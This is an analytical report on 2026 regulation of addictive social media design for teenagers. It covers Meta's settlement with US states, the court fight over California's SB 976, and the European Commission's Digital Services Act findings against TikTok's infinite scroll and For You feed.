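She has spent three and a half hours on the apps, but only two of those hours count toward her daily allowance. The allowance renews at midnight, but the night block starts then too, so she cannot scroll again until six.

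Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two-hour limit, unless they are compilations of short clips or have been padded with silence or a still picture. Once the two hours are up, Meta also may not suggest that the user watch a long video, send a message or switch to its other app. The exemption is based on the idea that a long programme is less compulsive than a stream of clips. This is plausible, though the Netflix experiment suggests that autoplay can make people watch long videos for longer too.

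Most teenagers may never reach the limit. Meta projected internally that users of all ages would average 46 minutes a day on Instagram in 2026, less than the time needed to trigger the first pause. The rules mainly affect heavy users. That makes sense if the worst problems are concentrated among them, but it does little for a teenager who feels worse after half an hour of looking at classmates' photos.

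Béjar makes a similar objection in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026). He calls the settlement a "significant milestone" but compares the daily cap to rationing cigarettes, because the recommendations stay the same. He also complains that "it allows Meta to define harm". His analogy assumes that the content causes much of the damage. Lost sleep depends more on the hours of use, and the night block directly restricts late scrolling. The phone experiments also suggest that limits can reduce use, although the participants were adults who chose their own limits.

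### Age checks and the auditor

These rules do not protect teenagers whose accounts list an adult age. Meta must have a system by late August 2027 that sorts users into children under 13, teenagers and adults. The agreement caps the share of teenagers the system may mistake for adults.

| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from another company | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own, after one year | 7% | 14% |
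| Meta's own, after two years | 5% | 10% |

If Meta uses its own method, it could therefore meet the target after the first year with up to 70 in every thousand younger teenagers still on adult accounts. Users whose age Meta has not assessed within 14 days of signing up get a teenager's account, whatever age they gave, and so does anyone who refuses an additional check. This prevents teenagers from keeping an adult account by refusing a check, but some adults will have to provide a face scan or an identity document to use their accounts normally. Meta may not keep data collected only for age checks longer than it needs to.

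Meta must build a model to detect children under 13, who should not have accounts, and run it on every account within two years. When it removes a child's account, it must also check the child's friends.

An independent auditor will examine Meta's data, systems and internal documents and report to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

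Meta must give the auditor figures on how well the pauses work for teenagers who average at least 60 or 90 minutes a day. Researchers could use these figures to learn whether interruptions reduce use among heavy teenage users.

### A second phase that depends on rivals

In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta argues that limits on its own apps will achieve little: "When teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." The claim is self-interested but partly true, at least of the adults who left Facebook in the 2020 deactivation trial.

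The agreement therefore has a second phase, which starts only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt equivalent limits. Meta's night block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would fall to 60 minutes on each app. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose half her daily allowance, but one who spends an hour each on Instagram and Facebook could continue to do so.

This is a collective action problem, in which companies might all prefer a safer market but none wants to go first. Suppose two companies compete for the same teenagers. A company that sets limits alone loses 4 units of revenue as users leave, and its rival gains 3. If both set limits, each loses only 2, since neither attracts the other's users. Limits also save a company 3 units by reducing lawsuits and reassuring parents. With these invented numbers, each company's gain or loss is as follows.

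| | Rival sets no limits | Rival sets limits |
|---|---|---|
| Company sets no limits | 0 | +3 |
| Company sets limits | −1 | +1 |

The company earns more without limits, whatever its rival does. Yet both would be better off if both had limits (+1 each) than if neither did (0). A rule that binds both solves this problem, but only if limits save each company enough. If they saved each company only 1 unit, both would lose by adopting them together, and persuading them would take the threat of lawsuits or legislation, not just coordination.

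Meta has already accepted limits, so it gains if its competitors accept them too, but it would then have to pay the states more. The settlement guarantees them about $11.7 billion in ten instalments and adds up to $5 billion if the rivals agree to limits. Smaller payments for legal costs and an older dispute over Facebook users' data bring the maximum to $17.2 billion. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) explains that a separate deal with Texas takes the total to about $18 billion. The extra payment for the rivals' agreement, at most $500 million a year, is less than Meta's advertising revenue for a day. Meta may think that is a fair price for stopping teenagers from moving to TikTok, or it may expect never to have to pay it.

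Meta has reason to doubt that the second phase will take effect. TikTok, YouTube and Snap must each accept the limits by signing an agreement with a state, by becoming subject to a law, or by adopting them voluntarily and passing an independent audit. Each must also have age checks at least as strict as Meta's and face at least five years of audits. Any one of them can therefore block the second phase by refusing. For Meta to owe the extra money, any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must generally also owe the states at least as much as Meta's additional payments. Meta's open letter asked only TikTok and YouTube to join, though the agreement requires Snap as well.

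Up to $5 billion for the states now depends on whether they can bind Meta's competitors. That should encourage them to keep pressing, and if a company refuses to sign, a state legislature can impose the limits by law. The money also gives the states a financial interest in this particular set of limits, even if the auditor's figures support a different set. If the second phase never starts, the daily limit and night block will last only five years.

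### What stays the same

Personalised ranking remains the default, but from late December 2026 Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. It must offer the choice soon after identifying a new teenage account and again every 90 days, unless the user turns the reminders off, and it may not preselect an answer. The option could matter as much as the time limits, given how much a chronological feed reduced use in the 2020 election experiment. But participants in that experiment could not choose their feed, and many teenagers will probably keep the personalised feed they know.

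Turning off autoplay is also optional, although a parent can require it. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. The pauses will interrupt scrolling, but the feed still has no end. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law objects that the deal relies too heavily on parents instead of changing the algorithms that keep children on the apps. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) argues that the settlement leaves harmful data practices in place.

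Jain's criticism is fair for ranking and autoplay but weaker for the time limits, which apply unless a parent intervenes. A teenager with inattentive parents still gets the full protection of the night block but is much less likely to get a chronological feed.

The second phase also has a gap. For it to begin, any new social media platform with at least 5 million American teenage users a month who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it would have to accept the limits too. But the definition leaves out products mainly for messaging, video games, virtual reality or AI chatbots. If teenagers left Instagram for a chatbot, the second phase could begin without the chatbot's owner accepting any limits.

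Supporters see the deal as a large improvement on what Meta offered before. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, expects hidden like counts, fewer notifications and an optional non-algorithmic feed to reduce compulsive use and social comparison. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media called the settlement imperfect but said it includes many of the protections her organisation had sought. Jackson also reports a concern that some of the terms would be unconstitutional if a law or a court had imposed them. The settlement leaves that dispute unresolved because Meta agreed to the terms voluntarily.

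### No admission, and no results yet

Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability. The agreement does not set a standard of care for other companies, and claimants generally cannot use it as evidence against Meta in other lawsuits. It also does not affect the claims of individuals and school districts. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, predicted that Meta's attempt to stem those lawsuits "won't work", and they have continued since.

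Florida refused to join the settlement, so it keeps any claims it has against Meta. The settlement does not require Meta to extend the changes abroad, and Meta has said they will apply only in the United States.

As of early December 2026, it is too early to judge whether Meta is complying, because none of the deadlines for the main protections has passed. The agreement took effect on 27 August, and Meta's first payment was due within 30 days. The pauses and the chronological feed are due by late December, most of the time limits by late February 2027, and the age checks by late August 2027. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company had already begun some of the changes over the previous year.

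## California's law on addictive feeds and the free speech objection

Meta agreed to its limits on teenagers, so no court had to decide whether a state could impose them by law. California tried to impose its own limits in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976). The act bars companies from giving anyone under 18 a personalised feed without a parent's consent. The companies argue that ranking posts is a form of speech protected by the First Amendment.

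### What counts as an addictive feed

California's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5* defines a feed as addictive if it selects or orders several user posts using information that the viewer has provided or that is otherwise associated with the viewer or their device. The definition does not mention compulsion, time spent or infinite scroll. Netflix's own programmes fall outside it, even though they autoplay, because Netflix, not its users, supplies them.

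Seven exceptions allow a company to use or show:

- information that it does not keep and that has nothing to do with the viewer's past activity
- search terms that it does not keep
- privacy and accessibility settings, technical details of the device, and signals that the viewer is a minor
- posts or accounts that the viewer has expressly asked for, if nothing else about the viewer affects the choice and videos don't start automatically
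- private messages
- the next item in an existing series from the same source, again without autoplay
- anything it needs in order to comply with the Act

Without parental consent, a company can still show a 15-year-old a chronological feed of the accounts she follows. The feed uses information about whom she follows, but it is legal because she asked for those accounts. It becomes illegal if the company adds suggestions based on her other activity or if the videos play automatically.

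If she searches for "volcanoes", the company can show her the results it would show anyone who typed that word. It cannot move eruption videos to the top because she watched several last week, or save the search to help choose tomorrow's feed.

Under the Act, a company needs a parent's consent to show a child a personalised video feed, such as TikTok's For You page, because the feed picks each video using what the child has watched before. Without consent, the company could still show the child an endless list of the videos that hold the average viewer longest, because that list would use no information about the child. The Act restricts personalisation, which is only one method of engagement optimisation.

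### Consent, default settings and age

Even with parental consent, a minor gets only one hour a day of the personalised feed unless a parent changes the setting. *Health and Safety Code section 27002* also requires companies to hide like counts and make minors' accounts private by default. Without parental consent, companies may not send minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays from September to May.

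A parent who agrees to a personalised feed can still sue the company over harm to the child's mental health, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 976* (2024). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act itself.

Until the end of 2026, the restrictions apply only to users a company knows are minors. From 1 January 2027, a company must treat every user in California as a minor unless it has reasonably determined that the person is an adult or has a parent's consent.

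### The argument that ranking is speech

The constitutional objection has four steps.

1. Selecting and ordering other people's posts is expression.
2. SB 976 restricts that expression.
3. A law that restricts expression must pass heightened scrutiny.
4. SB 976 would fail.

Heightened scrutiny has two main levels. If a law depends on what speech communicates, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. If a law is neutral about content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, and the law must serve an important aim without being much broader than necessary.

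The first step relies on older Supreme Court cases. In 1974 the Court held that Florida could not force a newspaper to print replies from politicians it had criticised. In 1995 it held that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a parade include a group whose message they did not want. The newspaper and the parade organisers had not written everything they presented, but they had chosen what to include.

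The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to social media in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It also said that Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they enforce their own content standards in their main feeds. Meta (2025) relies on this passage in its complaint against SB 976, arguing that its "expressive choices" affect all of its feeds.

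But the justices expressly did not rule on feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", with no regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion what should happen if an algorithm automatically shows each person whatever it predicts they will like. SB 976 raises almost the same question, except that real feeds combine such predictions with content rules.

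### The Ninth Circuit's ruling in 2025

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued in November 2024. Judge Edward Davila blocked the notification limits and a few other provisions that December but left the feed rules in place. NetChoice appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the whole Act while it considered the case.

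In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the three judges held that NetChoice could not argue on its members' behalf about personalised feeds, because whether a feed is speech depends on how each company's algorithm works. An algorithm that promotes the platform's own message is probably protected, while one that gives users what they appear to want probably is not.

NetChoice also asked the court to strike down the feed rules for everyone. To succeed, it had to prove that the Act's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. If the Act covered 1,000 services and NetChoice proved that three of them had expressive feeds, a court would still know nothing about the other 997. NetChoice had described in detail only how YouTube, Facebook and Instagram work, and the judges raised questions about ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com. Nelson conceded that current doctrine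 may make such a showing unrealistic.

The judges blocked the rule on like counts. Under that rule, a company could show a teenager a post but could not tell her how many people liked it. The rule therefore depended on what the company communicated and had to pass strict scrutiny. It failed because California could have encouraged voluntary filters or educated families about them instead. The judges did not have to decide whether like counts harm anyone.

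The judges applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld private accounts by default. The setting is content-neutral, since a teenager's connections can send her any message a stranger could. It also plausibly reduces the urge to post for the approval of a worldwide audience. The judges considered the challenge to age checks premature because California had not yet written the rules, and they rejected a claim that the Act was too vague.

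### A mirror or an editor

Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately and described their own systems. Davila ruled against them on 5 August 2026 in the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). According to PPC Land, the companies supplied the details missing from NetChoice's case, and those details counted against them.

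Davila divided each feed into two stages. First, the company removes or demotes posts that break its rules, such as hate speech, and he accepted that these rules express a view. Then a program ranks the remaining posts by the user's predicted reactions. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". By this reasoning, a company that shows someone cat videos expresses no opinion about cats. SB 976 leaves companies free to enforce their content rules, so in his view it doesn't affect the expressive stage.

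The companies said their feeds carry a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila answered that nobody at the companies decides which posts are interesting, and that choosing to maximise engagement was not a message either, even though people made that choice.

One objection is that newspaper editors also print what they think readers will enjoy, and an editor who runs cat stories only to sell papers still has First Amendment protection. But the editor has read the stories and decided that the paper should carry them, while no one at YouTube has watched most of its 20 billion videos. This difference is real but one of degree, since people design the ranking program and choose its goals.

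Some of those choices look more editorial than Davila allows. In 2020, Facebook's employees weakened one ranking signal for political and health posts because it spread falsehoods, and the company stopped counting angry reactions for similar reasons. The company made these changes through the scoring formula, but they were still judgements about what material deserved a large audience. Davila's division fits a feed less well when its owner adjusts the formula to favour some subjects or attitudes than when the feed only predicts clicks.

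The mirror is also inaccurate. Studies of Twitter and X found that the ranked feed favoured political tweets that people said they did not want, and values that they did not share. That doesn't rescue the companies' argument, because a feed can misjudge its users without expressing anything. (The companies' position also sits awkwardly with Section 230, which protects them because the posts are other people's speech.)

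Because Davila rejected the first step of the argument, California did not have to justify the law under heightened scrutiny. If a higher court disagrees with him, the state will need evidence that personalisation itself harms teenagers. Most existing research compares using an app with not using it, so California would have trouble meeting the strict standard.

### What teenagers lose

Teenagers have their own First Amendment rights, including a right to receive other people's speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey (2026) argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the Act violates those rights by blocking recommendations of other users' posts. Calvert (2026) also objects, in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content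 efficiently.

Davila replied that the Act removes nothing and that teenagers can still search. The companies had argued that search is inadequate on services with so much material. They have a point, because a teenager cannot search for a subject she has never heard of. But she can also follow accounts, browse lists of popular posts or ask a parent for consent, so the Act restricts only one way of discovering speech.

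This objection is harder to dismiss than the companies' claim about their own speech, because the recommended videos are their creators' speech even if the algorithm expresses nothing. Davila considered the point only briefly, and his answer relied partly on his conclusion that the companies' feeds are not expressive.

California also did not clearly separate personalisation from content in its own evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that at a hearing in June the state gave the example of a girl who passed out after her feed showed her a video about the "blackout challenge". The video was dangerous because of its content, and a chronological feed could also have shown it to her if she followed the account that posted it.

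### Where the law stands

Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the feed rules during the companies' appeal. He found that they had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). On 6 October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended the law in a court filing, arguing that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children (MediaPost's *California To Court*, 2026).

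The August rulings left the Act's provisions as follows.

| Rule for users under 18 | Position |
|---|---|
| No personalised feed without a parent's consent | Enforceable |
| One hour a day of personalised feed by default | Enforceable |
| Parents can make the app open on an unpersonalised feed | Enforceable |
| Private accounts by default | Enforceable |
| No notifications at night or in school hours without consent | Blocked in 2024 |
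| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default | Blocked in 2024 |
| Companies disclose their number of minor users each year | Blocked in 2024 |
| Like counts hidden by default | Blocked in 2025 |
| Restrictions extend to users of unknown age | From 1 January 2027 |

Meta's settlement with the states includes versions of several blocked rules, but it does not bind TikTok, YouTube or Snap.

### New York and Utah

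The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 976 (Skinner)* (2024) describes the Act as based on New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which became law in June 2024. New York also requires a parent's consent for personalised feeds and for notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., but it has no rules on school hours or like counts. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, proposed detailed rules in September 2025. They would cover services whose users spend at least a fifth of their time in such feeds, and require companies that check identity documents to offer another way to prove age. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the rules become final.

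Utah took a different approach and fared worse in court. Its 2024 law required platforms to check users' ages and turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications for minors. Federal judge Robert Shelby blocked it that September. He held that the law was content-based because it singled out services for social interaction, and he applied strict scrutiny. He found that Utah had not shown a clear causal link between social media and poor mental health, and that the law left the same features untouched on other kinds of sites.

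NetChoice made a similar argument about SB 976, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it because California's law covers personalised feeds of users' posts whether or not a site is mainly social. Utah's law focused more closely on the features that plaintiffs call addictive, including autoplay, for which there is direct experimental evidence, but California's broader wording has so far fared better in court.

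### Age checks and anonymous adults

To keep teenagers out of personalised feeds, a company has to determine which users are adults. Critics object that this burdens adults who want to stay anonymous, such as an employee who posts about misconduct at work. Checking an identity document or scanning a face creates a record that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

An adult who refuses an age check can still use the service without a personalised feed. Davila also found in 2024 that companies could estimate ages in the background without asking users for anything, though this means analysing their behaviour more closely. From January 2027, another Californian law will require phone and computer operating systems to send apps a signal giving the user's age bracket. That could protect anonymity better, since an app can learn that someone is over 18 without learning their name.

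The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would require companies to use age-check methods with measurable accuracy, publish a report on them and let users appeal. It estimates that the checks would cost the largest services about $83,000 on average in the first year. EPIC's *SB 976 Rulemaking Comments* (2026) praises the proposal for protecting privacy and speech, though EPIC also supported the state in court.

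Even accurate age checks would mistake many adults for minors. If 20 million adults in California used these services and a check got 2% of them wrong (both numbers are invented), 400,000 would have to appeal or go without a personalised feed.

The rules were still not final in late November. The California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) says officials were reviewing public comments, after which another state office has 30 working days to examine the rules. A full 30-day review would run past 1 January. The Act itself sets the date for the new duty, so companies may have to decide for themselves what counts as a reasonable check.

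### Whether an unpersonalised feed is safer

A chronological feed can show people more posts from untrustworthy sources, as it did on Facebook in the 2020 election experiment. Supporters of SB 976 can reply that the feed also cut the time people spent on the app, which is closer to the law's purpose. The participants were also adults in the middle of an election.

The Act also does not require chronological order. The California Attorney General points out that young people can search, follow or block sources and see a chronological feed. Companies can also remove harmful posts, choose material suitable for minors, or rank posts by a measure of quality that is the same for everyone.

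The Act does restrict the more promising alternative, a feed personalised to what users say they want. To rank new posts, a company would have to predict a teenager's opinion of them from her earlier survey answers. Because those answers are information associated with her, the company would probably need a parent's consent, just as it would for a feed tuned to keep her scrolling. The attorney general can create exceptions that help to protect minors and could exempt such feeds, but his proposed rules deal only with age checks and parental consent.

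## TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to find and reduce dangers in their own services, whereas California's law bars companies from showing children a specific kind of feed without a parent's consent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks whether the platforms have complied. TikTok has become the main test of whether the duty to reduce dangers covers engagement optimisation.

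### A duty that does not wait for an injury

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to children and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. Under Article 35, the companies must reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

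Suppose a new feature makes one teenager in a thousand lose enough sleep to become ill. On a platform with 10 million teenage users, it would injure 10,000 of them. Each would struggle to prove in court, as K.G.M. had to, that the feature was to blame. The Commission can act on the risk to all 10,000 without identifying any of them, though a fine under the Act would not compensate them. It can also act against a company that never investigated the risk, even if the feature later turns out to be harmless.

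The American dispute over design and content matters less under the DSA, because its duties cover harm from lawful posts as well as from features. However, DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* points out that Article 34 does not mention addictive design. The closest reference is in Recital 83, part of the Act's introduction, which says that risks to well-being may come from interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty.

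### Points for watching videos

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. The new app's rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 February | The Commission opens a broad investigation of TikTok |
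| April | TikTok Lite reaches France and Spain |
| 17 April | The Commission demands the risk assessment for Lite within 24 hours |
| 22 April | It opens a separate case on Lite and threatens to suspend the rewards |
| 24 April | TikTok suspends the rewards itself |
| 5 August | TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme from the EU becomes legally binding |

TikTok's withdrawal of the programme became binding 105 days after the case opened. TikTok also promised not to bring the programme back in another form. It had argued that the rewards were only for adults and that it limited how many points people could earn each day by watching. The Commission doubted that TikTok's age checks could keep children out.

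This was an easy case for several reasons. The Commission suspected TikTok of launching the programme without first properly assessing the risks, which breaks the rules even if no one is harmed. The programme paid people to watch, so no theory of habit was needed to show that it encouraged viewing. TikTok could also drop a new programme in two countries without changing its main app. Infinite scroll, by contrast, is how hundreds of millions of people use TikTok, and removing it could cost the company a lot of advertising revenue. Because TikTok gave way, the Commission never had to decide how much compulsive use a feature must cause before it breaks the law.

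### The findings of February 2026

The broad investigation moved much more slowly. On 6 February 2026, almost two years after opening it, the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the Act. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system, the program that ranks the feed.

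According to the Commission, these features constantly reward users with new content and shift the brain into "autopilot mode". It cites research suggesting that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". The Commission's cautious wording about self-control is probably closer to the truth than its description of a brain on autopilot. Experiments have linked autoplay and ranking to longer use, but not to compulsive use. The Commission also drew on TikTok's internal data and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. Preliminary findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed this evidence.

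The complaint about TikTok's risk assessment is easier to prove. The Commission says TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long children spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, and that it is "by far" the platform that 13- to 18-year-olds use most after midnight (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*).

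Those figures do not prove compulsion, because the most popular app among teenagers would probably be the most used at midnight even if its users had perfect self-control. Comparing the share of each app's use that happens at night would be a better test. But Article 34 required TikTok to examine such evidence, so leaving it out could be a breach even if a good study would have found a harmless explanation. TikTok publicly denied the findings as a whole, and if its risk reports did analyse night-time use, it can show them to the Commission.

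TikTok gave a fuller answer on its safety tools. Desmarais, in *TikTok’s 'addictive' design breaches EU law, European Commission says*, describes a daily limit that is set to one hour for users aged 13 to 17. The Commission considers it weak because users can easily dismiss the warning. TikTok replied that experts agree on no single right amount of screen time, so it offers a range of tools and lets people decide. These include sleep hours, which prompt users to close the app at night, and "missions" that award badges for keeping to a limit. (The badges use a reward to discourage use, much as a streak uses one to encourage it.)

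The company's point about choice is reasonable for adults, and optional limits helped the adults in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But many of those participants could not override their limits right away, whereas a 13-year-old can dismiss TikTok's warning immediately.

The Commission also criticised TikTok's parental controls, because parents need time and skill to set them up. TikTok can point to its Family Pairing tool, which lets parents set time limits, receive activity reports and block certain search terms. The Commission's objection would apply to almost any parental control, so it is an argument for safer defaults, like the time limits in Meta's settlement with the American states.

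### A less attractive app

The Commission wants TikTok to change "the basic design of its service". It suggests introducing effective breaks, including at night, changing the recommender system, and disabling infinite scroll "over time". "Over time" could mean phasing the feature out, or stopping the feed after someone has scrolled for a while, which would be a much smaller change.

Edward Taelman, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, told Daher that the Commission was in effect asking TikTok to design "a less 'attractive' app". That fairly describes the commercial cost. For users, the Commission will have to show that its remedies mostly make the feed less "moreish", in Kleinberg and colleagues' term, rather than less interesting.

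If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. Actual fines can be far smaller. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules. An order to redesign the feed could cost TikTok more than the fine.

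### What TikTok's own tests found

Some of the best public evidence about TikTok's tools comes from the United States. In October 2024 more than a dozen state attorneys general sued the company, accusing it of harming children and misleading the public. Kentucky's lawyers had meant to black out parts of their complaint, but the text remained readable and the American broadcaster NPR published it.

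According to the complaint, TikTok had determined that it takes 260 videos to form a viewing habit. Kentucky's lawyers noted that a video can be as short as eight seconds.

260 videos × 8 seconds = 2,080 seconds, or just under 35 minutes

They concluded that an average user was likely to become addicted in less than 35 minutes, because 260 videos of eight seconds each take just under 35 minutes. The conclusion doesn't follow. Most videos last longer than eight seconds, and at 30 seconds each, 260 of them would take over two hours. The 260-video figure was also for forming a habit, which is much milder than an addiction. And the people who watch 260 videos are largely those who already like the app, so their return does not prove that the videos changed them. The figure is better evidence that TikTok studied how habits form than of how fast people become addicted.

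The test of the time-limit prompt is more damaging. Teenagers' use of TikTok fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107 with the prompt, which appeared after an hour by default. That is a 1.4% drop, compared with 16% for the optional limits in the phone experiment. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and the complaint alleges that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage.

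TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". It said it removes suspected underage users and had voluntarily introduced safeguards such as default time limits and private accounts for those under 16. It also criticised NPR for publishing material under a court seal. The company may well have improved its tools since those tests, and a project manager does not speak for the whole company. But the tests measured a fall of 90 seconds, which is small in any context. This result supports the Commission's view that a warning users can dismiss does little, at least for the version TikTok tested.

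### The challenge to the For You feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued further preliminary findings about TikTok, covering its For You feed, the stream of videos it recommends to each user. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. This is usually harmless with cookery videos, but the Commission believes repeated videos about sadness or body image can damage mental health.

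Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described the case as "addressing a business model" and as the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. They also said TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly. That would make it harder for TikTok to argue that it could not have foreseen them.

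The proposed remedy targets engagement optimisation directly. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences. TikTok already has a "not interested" button, but the Commission says it does little to reduce how often harmful videos appear. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control".

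Suppose a girl watches a video about extreme dieting to the end, feels worse, and taps "not interested". Her viewing time counts in favour of similar videos and her tap counts against them, so what she sees next depends on how much weight TikTok gives each. If TikTok ignored viewing time, only the tap would count. But most people rarely tap anything while watching short videos, so without viewing time TikTok would know less about both what they enjoy and what upsets them. The Twitter audit gives some support for using stated preferences, but nobody has shown how well this would work on TikTok.

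The evidence of harm is also incomplete. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, cites two Amnesty International studies that found children who engaged with mental health videos could be drawn towards depressive and suicidal content. Studies of what a feed recommends can show that the risk is real, but not how many children become ill because of it or how many would have searched for the same videos themselves.

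### No final decision yet

The February findings were still preliminary when the November ones appeared. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence, reply in writing and propose its own solutions, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it reaches a decision. TikTok has promised to challenge the February findings by every available means, but it cannot appeal until the Commission issues a decision on its design. According to Barhebréus in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the only binding commitments from the broad investigation are those the Commission accepted in December 2025 on a public archive of adverts.

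Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, mentions another set of preliminary findings against TikTok, from July 2026, on protecting children. She expects the rabbit-hole case to affect other very large platforms with similar feeds.

Meta has faced a parallel investigation since May 2024, when the Commission said the design of Instagram and Facebook might stimulate behavioural addictions in children and lead them into rabbit holes. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that both Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. This is a separate issue from addictive design, but it matters here because researchers need such data to measure what feeds do. The Commission is also examining Snapchat's design.

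### An off switch for everyone

On 11 November 2026, five days after the rabbit-hole findings, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a broad reform of consumer law. It had proposed a separate law on children's safety, the KIDS Act, in September. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes the two proposals as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in the provisions that create duties.

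Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that companies would have to let users disable features that they designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. A company could therefore not avoid this requirement by saying that it only meant to make the app convenient.

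*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal also counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law usually protects people from tricks that make them buy something. Under this rule, a trick that makes someone scroll for another hour could also be unfair, even if the service is free. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that breaking any of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so a regulator would not have to show that a missing off switch had changed anyone's behaviour.

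The Commission considered having companies turn addictive design features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission rejected the idea partly because of the disruption to business models and consumers' experience. She compares giving users an off switch to cookie banners, which wore people down with choices. She adds that 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in, though people who answer a public consultation are seldom typical consumers.

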